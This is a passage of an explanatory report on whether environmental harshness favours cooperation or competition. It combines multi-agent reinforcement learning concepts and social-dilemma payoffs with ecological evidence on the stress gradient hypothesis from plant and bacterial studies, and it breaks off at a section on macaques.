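# Does environmental harshness push learning agents toward cooperation or competition?

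## Harshness, cooperation and learning agents: the basic ideas

An environment is harsh for an organism or artificial agent when some feature of it lowers the agent's expected return or survival. Thin soil is harsh for a tree, as is a long winter for a deer. Biologists and social scientists have long asked whether such conditions lead neighbours to help each other or to fight over what remains. Computer scientists can study the same question with software agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, where the experimenter sets how fast food grows back.

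Hardship could plausibly push agents toward either cooperation or competition. It can make a partner valuable, since two families who pool their stores may both get through a winter that would have killed either one alone. It can also make a rival a threat, because when only one meal remains, whatever one eats the other loses. Lettinga, Jacquet and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental adversity is associated with lower investment in collective actions*, acknowledge that in theory the effect of adversity on human cooperation "could go either way". People might pool resources against a famine, or they might have to concentrate on their own needs. *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs* traces the old view that hardship promotes cooperation to Peter Kropotkin, the Russian naturalist and anarchist, and to the idea that organisms cooperate when a predator or a bad climate gives them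 a common enemy.

The stress gradient hypothesis is ecologists' version of the idea that harshness favours cooperation. It holds that positive interactions between organisms become more frequent or more important, relative to competition, as environmental stress rises. Most of these interactions are facilitation, in which one organism benefits a neighbour and neither is harmed, as when a desert shrub happens to shade a seedling. In *Positive interactions and interdependence in communities*, Bertness, Cavieres and colleagues (2024) count heavy pressure from consumers, such as grazing animals, as stress alongside physical conditions. *Global shifts towards positive species interactions with increasing environmental stress* brings together 727 tests of the hypothesis in plant communities.

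Cooperation between agents that choose their actions means behaviour that raises their joint return above what they get when each acts only for itself. Conflict means spending effort to reduce what another agent gets, for example by attacking or excluding it. Competition often involves no conflict, as when two deer strip the same bush without attacking or excluding each other.

### Scarcity, hazard and variance

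Harshness covers too many different conditions to expect a single answer. Maestre, Callaway and colleagues argued in *Refining the stress-gradient hypothesis for competition and facilitation in plant communities* (2009) that the kind of stress matters. They predicted that when the stress is a shortage of a resource such as water, and the neighbouring species have similar ways of life, neighbours could harm each other at both the mild and severe ends of the stress gradient.

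It helps to split harshness into scarcity, hazard and variance. Scarcity is a low average supply of the resource agents need, or a supply that is low relative to how much they need to survive. A household whose steady wage barely covers the rent faces scarcity. Hazard is the chance of sudden loss or death from a cause outside the group, such as the risk of flooding for a family in a comfortable house on a flood plain. Variance is how much supply fluctuates around its average, across time or between agents. A fishing crew whose nets are full one week and empty the next faces high variance, even if its yearly catch is excellent.

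Other fields make similar but not identical distinctions. *Specifying the timescale of early life unpredictability*, a study of child development, separates deprivation, threat and unpredictability. Its "threat" is harm from other people, which this report would count as conflict if it came from inside the group. In biology, *Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation* (Andras, Lazarus and Roberts, 2007) treats adversity as the mean of a distribution of environmental quality and uncertainty as its variance.

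An environment can be harsh in one of these respects and mild in the others. A hill farm that yields 2 sacks of grain every week is poor but steady. A valley farm that yields nothing in half of all weeks and 8 sacks in the other half averages 4 sacks a week, twice as much as the hill farm, but its yield varies far more. A farm below a weak dam yields a plentiful and steady 4 sacks every week, but a dam failure could destroy it in an afternoon. How neighbours can help each other depends on the farm. Valley farmers can lend each other grain if their bad weeks fall at different times. Lending does little for hill farmers, because they are all equally short, and farmers below the dam need to work on it together.

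Simulations can vary an environment's richness and its danger separately. *Cooperative control of environmental extremes by artificial intelligent agents* (2022) simulates a forest with one setting for the chance that a tree regrows and another for the chance that a fire starts, so the forest can be rich and dangerous or poor and safe.

The parts can affect each other, though. Andras and colleagues point out that an animal in a harsher place has to pass over food that no longer justifies the effort of getting it. Suppose food comes in items of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, all equally common. If every item is worth taking, the mean is 2.5 and the variance is 1.25. If the weather then turns cold and a 1-unit item takes more energy to get than it supplies, that item is worth nothing to the animal. The possible finds become 0, 2, 3 and 4, so the mean falls to 2.25 and the variance rises to about 2.19,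 even though the food itself is the same. (The general result assumes that more than half of the distribution stays worth taking.) An experimenter who raises the energy an agent needs to survive may therefore also raise the variance it experiences, and has to check which of the two changed its behaviour.

### How agents learn in a shared world

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards instead of instructions. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary, illustrated here with a software agent in an orchard laid out as a grid. The state is the full description of the orchard at one moment, including where every agent stands and which apples are ripe. The observation is the part of the state that the agent can see, perhaps only the squares in front of it. The agent takes an action, such as a step to the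 left, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number, such as 1 for an apple and 0 for anything else. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. It usually starts out close to random, and a learning algorithm adjusts it based on the rewards that follow the agent's actions.

The agent's goal is to maximise its return, the sum of all its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

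G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, an apple collected ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of an apple now; with γ = 0.99, it counts for about 0.90.

Hazard also reduces the value of future rewards in this sum. If an agent has a 5 per cent chance of dying at every step, and death ends all reward, then even with γ = 0.99 the apple ten steps away is worth only about 0.54. Hazard therefore shortens the agent's horizon however much food there is. Lettinga and colleagues argue similarly that people whose future is uncertain have less reason to cooperate, because cooperation often requires a sacrifice now for a benefit later.

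One simple way for an agent to learn is Q-learning, which Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, call a mainstream choice. The agent keeps a score for every action in every state. After each step, it estimates a new score for the action it took by adding the reward it just received to γ times the best score available in the new state. It then moves the old score part of the way toward that estimate. For example, if the old score is 2, the reward is 1, the best score in the new state is 3 and γ is 0.9, the estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the score rises from 2 to 2.17. The agent usually takes the action with the highest score, but occasionally picks one at random to keep learning about the alternatives. "Deep" versions replace the table of scores with a neural network, which can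 handle far more states than a table can list.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such learners into one environment. What happens next and the reward each agent receives depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' choices. The number of possible joint actions grows very fast with the number of agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of ten agents with five actions each, which makes 9,765,625 joint actions. A simple way to avoid this problem is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment.

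Single-agent methods assume that the environment's rules stay fixed, but they don't when the other agents, unlike the weather, are learning too. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the right policy against an opponent who always plays rock, but it becomes wrong once the opponent learns, even though the game looks the same. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that an independent learner's final scores reflect whatever the other agents were doing during training, so scores from a peaceful orchard hold only among peaceful neighbours.

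Rewards can also be misleading. If two agents share a reward and one walks away from a ripe apple just as its partner picks another, the first agent receives a point for walking away.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, chose independent learners to study what social behaviour a given learning rule produces. They describe independence as a kind of bounded rationality, in which agents do not reason about one another's learning. Such an agent never works out that its own restraint might teach a neighbour to show restraint later. It can still learn to cooperate, but only through the rewards it happens to collect.

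### Greed, fear and social dilemmas

Whether an agent benefits from cooperating depends on what it gets from each combination of choices. Game theorists model this with two players, who each either cooperate or defect, and four payoffs. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff.

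Leibo and colleagues call a game a social dilemma when it meets these conditions:

- R > P: both players do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation is better than cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R, or P > S, or both.

The last condition supplies the reason to defect. If T > R, a player can gain by exploiting a cooperator, and the motive is greed. If P > S, a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too, and the motive is fear. Three classic games differ in which motive is present. These are the payoffs Leibo and colleagues give for them, with the two motives worked out as differences:

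| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Chicken is named after two drivers who race toward each other, each wanting the other to swerve. A crash is the worst outcome for both, so a player who expects the other to defect by driving straight on should swerve. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or settle for a hare each, and the only risk is that a partner fails to turn up. Ibbotson, Jimenez-Romero and Page (2021), in *Dying to cooperate*, give a real example from Lamalera, Indonesia, where fishermen choose between hunting sperm whales as a team and catching small fish alone. Hardly anyone could land a whale alone, so the fishermen have little temptation to cheat the team. The Prisoner's Dilemma is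 the hardest of the three games because it combines the temptation to exploit a partner with the risk of being let down by one.

A little algebra shows how the motives combine. Let q be the chance that the other player cooperates. The expected gain from defecting instead of cooperating is then

q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S),

that is, greed weighted by the chance of meeting a cooperator plus fear weighted by the chance of meeting a defector. With the payoffs in the table, this gain is always 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so defection pays whatever the other does. In the Stag Hunt it is 1 − 2q, and cooperation pays once q is above one half. In Chicken it is 2q − 1, so cooperation pays when q is *below* one half. Harshness can thus change the better choice by altering greed or fear, or by altering what an agent can expect of its neighbours. The same push on q has opposite effects in Chicken and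 in the Stag Hunt.

Real dilemmas usually play out over many decisions. A herder, for example, may defect by grazing a few too many animals for years, partly in response to what the neighbours seem to be doing. Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to capture this. It is a game of many steps in which cooperation and defection are policies that agents have to learn. The researcher first picks a measure of behaviour, such as how often a policy attacks, and sets two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperation, those above the upper one count as defection, and those in between count as neither. The researcher then pairs cooperating and defecting policies in every combination and records the average long-run return to each side. These averages are the payoffs R, P, S and T. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the payoffs satisfy the conditions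 for a social dilemma from at least some starting states.

This means the payoffs can be measured. To model a famine, the experimenter slows the regrowth of food, which changes the four payoffs without anyone having to write a new matrix. The matrix also leaves out how hard each policy is to learn and how long its rewards take to arrive, and both can decide the outcome. Zheng and colleagues report that two Q-learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma come to cooperate when they retain past experience and give weight to the future. Leibo and colleagues measured payoffs in Gathering, an apple-picking game, and where these formed a dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet agents in Gathering that gave more weight to the future attacked more readily, probably because the reward for knocking out a rival comes only later, when the agent can pick apples undisturbed.

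### Selection, adjustment and learning

Suppose cooperation is more common in a harsh place than in a mild one. At least three different processes could have produced the difference.

Natural selection can change a population without any individual changing its behaviour. Ibbotson and colleagues simulated this with 100 hunters who only hunt stag and 100 who only hunt hare. Every hunter starts life with 20 units of energy and loses a fixed amount per time step, and raising that amount makes the world harsher. Hunters who run out of energy die, and the survivors have offspring with the same strategy. Stag hunters therefore become more common only if hare hunters die faster or have fewer offspring.

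Flexible adjustment happens within an individual's lifetime. The individual already has a rule that links conditions to behaviour, so it acts differently when conditions change. For example, an animal might huddle with others when it is cold and keep its distance when it is warm. Ibbotson and colleagues also looked for this kind of adjustment in an online version of the game, where people controlled the hunters and could choose their prey based on how harsh the environment was and how much energy they had left.

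In reward-driven learning, the consequences of an individual's own actions change the rule itself. In much of evolutionary game theory, players instead copy their more successful neighbours, with no reward-driven learning or literal birth and death. Zheng and colleagues describe this copying as looking outward, in contrast to reinforcement learning, where individuals learn from consequences. People seem to do some of both. By one experimental estimate that Zheng and colleagues cite, imitation accounts for about 62 per cent of strategic choices.

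The process that determines agents' strategies can reverse a result. *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games* (2020) compared reinforcement learners with agents following two fixed decision rules. Learning markedly raised cooperation where the social dilemma was weak and hindered it where the dilemma was strong. A finding from a model of inherited strategies is therefore worth testing with learners, but it is a weak guide to how they will behave.

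Survival also matters differently under selection and learning. Under selection, it counts automatically because dead individuals leave no more offspring. A learning agent only maximises its reward, and how starving affects that reward depends on the designer, who may end the agent's rewards for good or return it to the game a few steps later. Two simulations with the same food supply can therefore differ in harshness solely because they handle starvation differently.

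Training one group of agents in a poor world and another in a rich one, then comparing them, shows how scarcity affects what agents learn. Training a single group across many worlds and then observing it in a poor one tests whether the agents can adjust flexibly to scarcity, an ability they may have learned during training. Agents trained only in rich worlds may neither share nor fight effectively when food becomes scarce, because their learned scores for each action are still based on a world with enough apples.

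## What field studies found about stress and help between neighbours

The stress gradient hypothesis grew out of observations on the Rhode Island coast in the 1970s and 1980s. The ecologist Mark Bertness noticed that seaweeds and barnacles above the tides survived the heat only in groups, according to Brown University, where he worked. This was puzzling because organisms packed onto the same rock compete with one another, so crowding should have made survival harder.

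In *Positive interactions in communities* (1994), Bertness and Callaway argued that ecologists had enough evidence of help between neighbours to include it formally in the theory of how communities form. Experiments over the previous few decades had mostly looked for competition, and theory had focused on it too. The stress gradient hypothesis predicted where along a scale of stress each kind of interaction would dominate.

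### Why the balance can shift

A shrub can both harm and help a seedling beneath it. Its roots take water and nutrients the seedling could use, and its leaves block light. But the leaves also slow evaporation by shading the ground, and they break the wind. Fallen leaves can enrich the soil, and a thorny shrub may keep grazing animals away. The seedling's growth reflects the sum of these effects.

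Suppose seedlings of one species grow under shrubs of another all along a slope that gets hotter and drier toward the bottom. At the top, the soil is moist, so a seedling doesn't need the water that shade saves, and it would grow better in the open, where it gets more light. Further down, bare soil dries out between rains, and a seedling in the open wilts. Here shade may save more water than the shrub takes up, and the shrub probably takes up less because it grows more slowly. Its net effect has changed from harm to help, although it still provides shade and takes up water as it does at the top. Gardeners see something similar in hot, dry weather, when sparse beds wilt and dense ones survive.

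The argument holds only if the shrub itself can cope with the heat. Adams, Besozzi and colleagues (2021), in *A case for associational resistance*, describe the original mechanism as one in which a species better adapted to the stress holds the space, and its neighbours come to depend on it as conditions worsen. In their latest statement of the hypothesis, Bertness and colleagues also refer to species that benefit from "stress-tolerant neighbors".

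Stress could also have the opposite effect. Plants in a harsh place live "closer to the brink of existence" (Dormann 2002), so even a slight loss of resources may harm them severely. A neighbour that takes a tenth of the water does little damage on a wet site but may kill a plant on a dry one. Stress can therefore increase both the help and the harm from neighbours, and only measurement can show which grows faster.

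### Measuring what a neighbour does

The standard test is to remove a plant's neighbours. The University of Zurich's *relative neighbour effect* explains how ecologists did this in a large mountain experiment. They picked target plants, removed all other species within 10 cm of some of them, and left the vegetation around the others intact. After two growing seasons, they compared the two groups. Neighbours were harmful on balance if the cleared plants had grown more than the others, and helpful if they had grown less. Repeating the procedure at a mild site and a harsh one tests the hypothesis.

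Raw differences in weight are hard to compare between sites, because everything grows less where conditions are bad. Ecologists therefore often use the relative interaction index:

index = (with − without) / (with + without)

Here "with" is the target's performance beside its neighbours and "without" is its performance alone. The index runs from −1 to 1. Negative values mean net competition and positive values mean net facilitation. The numbers below are invented to show how it works:

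| Site | Weight without neighbour | Weight with neighbour | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 12 | 8 | (8 − 12) / 20 = −0.2 |
| Harsh | 4 | 6 | (6 − 4) / 10 = +0.2 |
| Extreme | 1 | 1 | (1 − 1) / 2 = 0 |

The index measures the neighbour's effect on the plant, not how well the plant is doing. The plant on the harsh site has a helpful neighbour and still weighs less than either plant on the benign site. The index can also rise without becoming positive. A move from −0.5 to −0.1 counts as a shift toward facilitation, but the neighbour is harmful at both values. Much of the disagreement over the hypothesis is about whether such a rise is enough to support it or the index itself must be positive.

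Removing neighbours also shows only their net effect, so an index of zero could mean that neighbours have no effect or that large benefits and large harms cancel out. The textbook account in Macmillan's *Positive interactions are more common in stressful environments* points out that the mountain experiment never measured how the target plants affected their neighbours, so nobody knows whether the help was mutual.

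### Mountains, then the world

*Positive interactions among alpine plants increase with stress* (Callaway, Brooker and colleagues, 2002) reports what is still the best-known single test of how stress affects help between neighbours. The experiment covered 115 species in 11 mountain ranges, pairing a subalpine site with a higher, alpine one. Competition dominated at most of the lower sites, but the overall effect of neighbours was positive at every high site. Neighbours helped most where early summer was cold, and competition prevailed where it was warm.

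Using one method across so many mountain ranges makes it unlikely that a local oddity produced the pattern. Dormann reports a similar result from removal experiments in the Arctic, where plants have generally done worse after losing their neighbours. These are averages, however, and certain species, including some cushion plants, may still suffer from neighbours high on a mountain. All of this evidence comes from cold places, which matters when applying it elsewhere.

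Eleven years later Qiang He, Bertness and Andrew Altieri asked whether the result held for other stresses. Their synthesis, *Global shifts towards positive species interactions with increasing environmental stress*, drew its 727 tests from 206 studies on six continents. Of these tests, 205 measured survival, 452 growth and 70 reproduction. The authors kept a study only if it compared plants with and without neighbours, and used the same species, at both low and high stress. They also checked that the stress was real. For each study they calculated

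gradient length = (performance at low stress − performance at high stress) / performance at low stress,

using plants without neighbours, and dropped any study that scored below 0.1. If plants weighed 10 grams alone at the mild end and 9.5 grams at the "harsh" end, the score was 0.05 and the study was out.

On survival, neighbours went from doing harm to giving help as stress rose. On growth and reproduction, they did less harm, but on average they still did harm. The result also depended on the kind of stress:

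| Stress | Neighbours' effect on survival, low → high stress | Neighbours' effect on growth, low → high stress |
|---|---|---|
| Grazing | strong harm → strong help | strong harm → weaker harm or none |
| Physical (salt, cold, wind) | strong help → stronger help | strong harm → strong help |
| Resource (water, nutrients, light) | neutral → strong help | strong harm → weaker harm or none |

Plants did not shift toward competition in any category. Longer stress gradients also produced larger shifts, as expected if stress is the cause. On a standardised scale, the average shift in survival was 0.65 where stress cut performance by 10 to 30 per cent and 1.03 where it cut performance by 60 to 90 per cent. For growth, the average shifts were 0.21 and 0.61.

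The type of plant affected how neighbours interacted at low stress more than it affected the direction of change as stress rose. Grasses tended to compete fiercely at low stress and merely stopped doing so at high stress, whereas trees often helped their neighbours even at low stress and helped more as stress rose. Trees are large enough to shade the ground and keep it moist, while grasses have dense, fibrous roots that compete well for soil resources.

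This is strong evidence that plants in harsh places suffer less from each other than plants in mild places, but much weaker evidence about what happens at intermediate levels of stress. About 95 per cent of the studies had only two or three levels of stress, and the analysis compared the lowest with the highest. In the earlier table of three invented sites, the index rises from −0.2 to +0.2 and then falls to 0. A researcher who sampled only the first and last sites would miss the fall, record a rise of 0.2 and count it in favour of the hypothesis.

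### A wider search with a different answer

Adams and colleagues searched much more widely, covering the literature from 1900 to 2019, and collected 1,662 studies of animals, bacteria, fungi, plants and Chromista, a kingdom that includes many algae. The studies covered 14 sources of stress and 11 kinds of response, from survival to immunity. Most importantly, the team included research whose authors had never mentioned the stress gradient hypothesis.

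The pooled effect was −0.2, slightly against the hypothesis. Results supported it only in bacteria and plants. The support was clear for bacteria, but for plants the range of plausible values just reached zero. Results for animals, fungi and Chromista all went against it.

The results varied at least as much when the data were divided in other ways. Under stress, interactions between different species became more positive (+0.3), while those within a species became more negative (−1.2). The gap was much wider in deserts, at +2.8 between species and −3.5 within them. The usual explanation is that members of one species need the same things, so they compete directly when those things are scarce. The survival data supported the hypothesis, but the growth and reproduction data opposed it. In the earlier synthesis by He, Bertness and Altieri, competition eased on all three measures, but on average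 neighbours helped each other only in survival.

The effect of stress also depended on the type of interaction. Parasites did less harm to their hosts under stress (+1.75), perhaps because a parasite gains nothing from a dead host. Mutualisms, in which both sides ordinarily benefit, deteriorated (−1.2). Adams and colleagues classified each interaction by how it worked without stress, which may explain part of the difference, because a relationship that starts out very good has more room to get worse. Still, the damage to existing partnerships seems hard to reconcile with a rule that hardship brings organisms together.

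The two large reviews measured slightly different things, which may explain some of their disagreement. Adams and colleagues required studies to have a stressor, a measured response to it and at least two interacting organisms. They did not require a comparison between organisms with and without neighbours, which was the core of the 2013 synthesis. Their effect sizes compare stressed with unstressed conditions, so a fall in growth could partly reflect direct damage from heat or shade rather than a change in how the organisms affected each other. This weakens the negative result for growth in particular. It does less to explain the difference between interactions within and between species, since stress should damage the organisms in both cases.

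Studies designed to test the hypothesis were more likely to find positive effects than studies that mentioned it only afterwards or not at all. Confirmation bias could explain this, but so could better study design, because researchers who have the hypothesis in mind are more likely to choose a real stress gradient and a suitable pair of species. The data can't show which explanation is right, so the near-unanimous support in the 2013 synthesis is probably somewhat weaker evidence than it seems.

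Adams and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "broadly relevant", but their numbers better fit the narrower claim that it describes plants and bacteria fairly well, especially when different species interact and survival is at stake.

### Where help fades

*Interaction intensity and importance along two stress gradients* (2011) contrasts the original idea in plant ecology, which implies that interactions become steadily more positive as conditions grow more severe, with some later studies that suggest a single peak. Under this hump-shaped hypothesis, the main rival to the original idea, help is greatest at moderate stress and declines toward the extreme.

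*A Synthetic Review of Feedbacks and Drivers of Shrub–Grass Interaction* (Hou, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an Oregon grassland where sagebrush improved the reproductive potential of grasses. This benefit first grew and then shrank as drought intensified. In south-eastern Spain, a shrub went from helping grasses to competing with them as drought got worse. Salt had a similar effect in a study of tamarisk shrubs growing with reeds and seepweed, a salt-tolerant herb. The plants competed at low salinity and helped each other at higher salinity, but the help collapsed once the salt exceeded what they could tolerate.

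Help probably declines under severe stress because the helping plant, or nurse, suffers too. A shrub can shade a seedling only while it has leaves. In *Flooding and Soil Properties Control Plant Intra- and Interspecific Interactions*, Pellegrini, Incerti and colleagues (2022) use this loss of vigour to explain why help rose and then fell as stress increased in earlier studies. In their own study of salt marshes, the effect of stress also depended on the species. As flooding increased on clay soil, sea lavender grew taller in mixed vegetation than among its own kind, while a neighbouring glasswort grew taller among its own kind.

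*Extreme stresses, niches, and positive species interactions along stress gradients* defends the original hypothesis, arguing that exceptions arise when researchers study gradients that are too weak, stresses that lie outside a species' niche (the range of conditions in which it can live), or several stresses that cancel each other out. Some of this is fair. If a seedling dies with or without a shrub, the index of the shrub's effect is zero divided by zero, which is meaningless. He, Bertness and Altieri also reanalysed a well-known Spanish study that had found competition at both ends of a rainfall gradient, and found that plants in bare patches did no worse at the drier end.

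But if this reply is used to place every collapse of facilitation under extreme stress outside the niche, the hypothesis becomes harder to refute and predicts less. Anyone who wants to know what will happen as a place gets harsher still has to account for the collapse, however it is classified.

Whether help between plants weakens under extreme stress depends partly on the number of neighbours. For *Density-dependence tips the change of plant–plant interactions under environmental stress*, Zhang and Tielbörger (2020) grew thale cress, a small weed common in laboratories, at four levels of salt and at densities from 2 to 20 plants per pot, and ran a matching computer model. In pots with 15 or 20 plants, the relative interaction index rose steadily from competition to facilitation as the salt increased. In pots with 2 or 3 plants, the index rose and then fell, so help was weaker under extreme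 stress than under high stress.

Their explanation is that plants relieve salt stress by shading the soil, which reduces evaporation, or by taking up salt. Stressed plants are smaller and each does less of this, so more plants are needed for the same relief, and two stunted plants in a pot are not enough. Facilitation therefore peaked at higher densities as stress increased. A straight rise and a hump can thus come from the same process observed at different densities. Most removal experiments can't detect this because they compare only "neighbours" with "no neighbours". The experiment also shows that facilitation can occur within a single species, although Adams and colleagues found a strongly negative average effect within species.

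### Whole communities, and what "more help" means

Removal experiments usually follow a handful of species. When ecologists look at entire communities, support for the hypothesis often thins out.

López, Valdivia and colleagues (2013), in *Co-occurrence Patterns along a Regional Aridity Gradient of the Subtropical Andes*, surveyed 25 sites across nearly 800 km of Bolivia and Argentina, where annual rainfall ranged from 90 mm to about 450 mm. At each site they laid out 100 small frames and recorded which plants appeared in each. They shuffled the records 5,000 times to estimate how often species would share a frame by chance. Species that share frames more often than chance predicts may be helping each other, and species that share them less often may be competing.

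When all plants were counted together, they shared sampling frames less often than chance would predict at most sites, which suggests competition. Shrubs and cacti tended to grow together, but the strength of that association neither rose steadily with aridity nor peaked at intermediate aridity, the pattern the rival hypothesis predicts. Herbs showed mostly neutral associations, which, if anything, dipped at intermediate aridity.

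The study did not find the pattern in the kind of place where, in theory, it should be clear. But the method is indirect, since two species may grow together because they thrive in the same soil or because their seeds land in the same spots, as López and colleagues acknowledge. The gradient also ran from semiarid to extremely arid, so it had no benign end from which a shift could start.

More recent evidence from the Tibetan Plateau avoids the first weakness because it uses the interaction index. *Traditional Removal Strategies Mitigate Shrub Encroachment Driven by Canopy Competition* found that the index was below zero at every elevation, meaning that shrubs competed with herbs even in high mountains, where the hypothesis is supposed to hold best. The authors suggest that the shrubs overwhelmed the smaller plants, and that without grazing animals, the herbs did not benefit from protection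 from grazing, one of the main benefits a shrub can offer.

Facilitation can increase in frequency or in intensity, and a study in the Swiss Alps examined both. Gallien, Zurell and Zimmermann (2018), in *Frequency and intensity of facilitation reveal opposing patterns along a stress gradient*, analysed 1,134 plots around Zermatt on a gradient from warm and dry to cold and wet, with a different stress at each end. They grouped plots with nearly identical conditions and looked for pairs of species in which one was both more likely to occur and more abundant where the other was present. They measured intensity by the increase in that species' cover. They first tested the method on simulated communities, to check that it could tell facilitation apart from two species preferring the same conditions.

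Facilitation was most intense at the cold end but most frequent at the dry end, where a larger share of species gave or received it. The stress gradient hypothesis is commonly worded as a claim that positive interactions become more frequent or more important as stress increases. Because it allows either measure, two ecologists could survey the same hillside and reach opposite conclusions about whether facilitation increases toward the cold.

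### Why a shortage differs from cold or salt

Most of the evidence from cold places supports the hypothesis, as does much of the evidence from salty places, but many of the exceptions come from dry places. Maestre and his coauthors revised the hypothesis in 2009 with this difference in mind.

A plant that shelters its neighbour from wind does not use up the shelter. Under drought, however, both plants need the same scarce water. A shrub's shade may save water for a seedling, but the shrub also takes up water, so the seedling benefits only if the shade saves it more water than the shrub takes from it.

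Díaz-Sierra, Rietkerk and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitation and competition deconstructed*, built a mathematical model of a dryland to follow both sides of this account. It contains a nurse plant, a smaller plant that it may protect, and the water in the soil. The nurse takes up water and blocks light. It also loosens the soil so that more rain soaks in, and it can shield the other plant from grazers. The share of rain that soaks in is

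I(n) = (βn + i₀) / (βn + 1),

where n is the nurse's biomass per square metre, β is how strongly it improves the soil, and i₀ is the share that soaks into bare ground.

With i₀ = 0.5, half the rain soaks into bare soil. At β = 0.003 and n = 500 grams, two values from the model, the share rises to 0.8. The nurse therefore adds 30 per cent of whatever falls. Now suppose that it drinks 0.2 mm of water a day. (In the model, light and not water limits the nurse's growth, so its thirst depends little on the rain.) Leaving evaporation and drainage aside, the sums come out like this:

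- With 2 mm of rain a day, the nurse adds 0.6 mm and drinks 0.2 mm, leaving a surplus of 0.4 mm for its neighbour.
- With 0.5 mm of rain a day, it adds 0.15 mm and drinks 0.2 mm, so its neighbour is 0.05 mm worse off.

The break-even point is about 0.67 mm of rain a day. Below it, the nurse plant improves the intake of rain, but rain rarely falls. Where rain is plentiful, the surplus is large, but the neighbour has no use for it and still loses light to the nurse. The nurse therefore helps most at intermediate rainfall. In the full model, too, the net effect becomes more positive as water increases, peaks and then declines.

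As grazing increased, the benefit of a neighbour could take several shapes, depending on which interactions the modellers switched on. Under water stress, they could add up the separate benefits and harms to get the total, as ecologists usually assume, but with grazing they could not, because the effects altered one another. For instance, a large nurse plant protects a small plant well and a large plant poorly, so anything that makes the protected plant grow also reduces its protection. This is one carefully chosen model and not a survey of drylands, but it shows that ordinary assumptions about rain and roots are enough to produce the hump-shaped curve.

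The distinction between resource shortages and other stresses is still too crude to be a rule. He, Bertness and Altieri found that shortages also moved survival toward facilitation. In the review by Adams and colleagues, combined drought and nutrient stress gave the strongest support of any condition, with an effect of 5.5, though the estimate was very uncertain. The review found deserts unfavourable on average (−0.8), but it notes that most desert studies measured growth, the outcome least likely to show facilitation. The useful question about a shortage is therefore whether a neighbour adds more to the supply than it consumes.

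### Bacteria

Bacteria allow a more controlled study of how stress affects help between neighbours, because researchers can set the exact dose of a poison. In *Exploring Bacterial Interactions Under the Stress Gradient Hypothesis*, Harris and Bennett (2025) argue for using selenium, which occurs naturally in soil and is also released by mining. Its soluble forms damage cells and deform their proteins. They argue that a metal has a single direct effect, whereas drought and salinity each impose several stresses at once.

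At low selenium concentrations, they expect bacteria to compete as usual, by taking nutrients or releasing antibiotics. As the concentration rises, the clean patches of soil shrink. Some bacteria can convert soluble selenium into its solid elemental form or into a gas that escapes from the soil. These bacteria may do this for their own benefit, since some draw energy from the reaction, but it also detoxifies the surroundings for species that could not have survived there. Much like the shrub, they tolerate the stress and reduce it for others, and they don't have to take clean soil from their neighbours.

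Harris and Bennett present this as a prediction, in an article that reviews earlier work and proposes experiments. The closest direct evidence they cite is that copper shifted compost bacteria toward facilitation, because some of the bacteria released molecules that bind the metal and so protected the others. They are also cautious about the favourable result for bacteria in Adams and colleagues, which rests on 185 papers, many of them not designed to test the hypothesis. Interactions also seem to be mostly negative in laboratory cultures but mostly positive in natural communities.

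Mandakovic, Aguado-Norese and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the stress gradient hypothesis in soil bacterial communities*, took 126 soil samples between 2,400 and 4,500 metres on an Andean slope in the Atacama Desert. The bottom of the slope is extremely dry and the top is extremely cold. They expected bacteria to occur together more often at both ends than in the middle, but did not find this. The balance of positive and negative associations changed with the presence of plant roots instead. The plants appeared to make conditions milder for the bacteria around them, so those bacteria may have been less exposed to the gradient than their altitude would indicate. The method has the same weakness as the Andean plant survey, because bacteria that occur together are not necessarily helping each other.

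### A tendency with conditions

In field studies, neighbouring plants usually harm each other less as conditions become harsher, and they often begin to help each other survive. This shift is most likely when a neighbour can relieve the particular stress, tolerates that stress well enough to keep relieving it, and does not consume more of the scarce resource than it provides. It is also more likely between different species than within one. There must be enough neighbours to make a difference, and the stress must stay within what both plants can tolerate.

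Where these conditions are not met, the evidence gives no reason to expect hardship alone to make neighbours useful to each other. A shrub can shelter its neighbours from frost, but in an equally harsh drought it can take the last of the water. The strongest evidence also comes from plants, which, unlike many animals, cannot leave a bad neighbour or decide to share with a good one.

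## Animals and people under hardship

Like learning agents, animals and people can choose how to treat their neighbours and change their behaviour in response to what happens to them. They are therefore a better guide to such agents than plants are, but still an imperfect one. A monkey that becomes calmer in the heat may be following an inherited rule rather than learning, and people also follow customs and laws. Researchers can also rarely assign animals or people to hardship at random, so they have to work out whether hardship changed the behaviour or the behaviour led to the hardship.

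### Macaques after a hurricane

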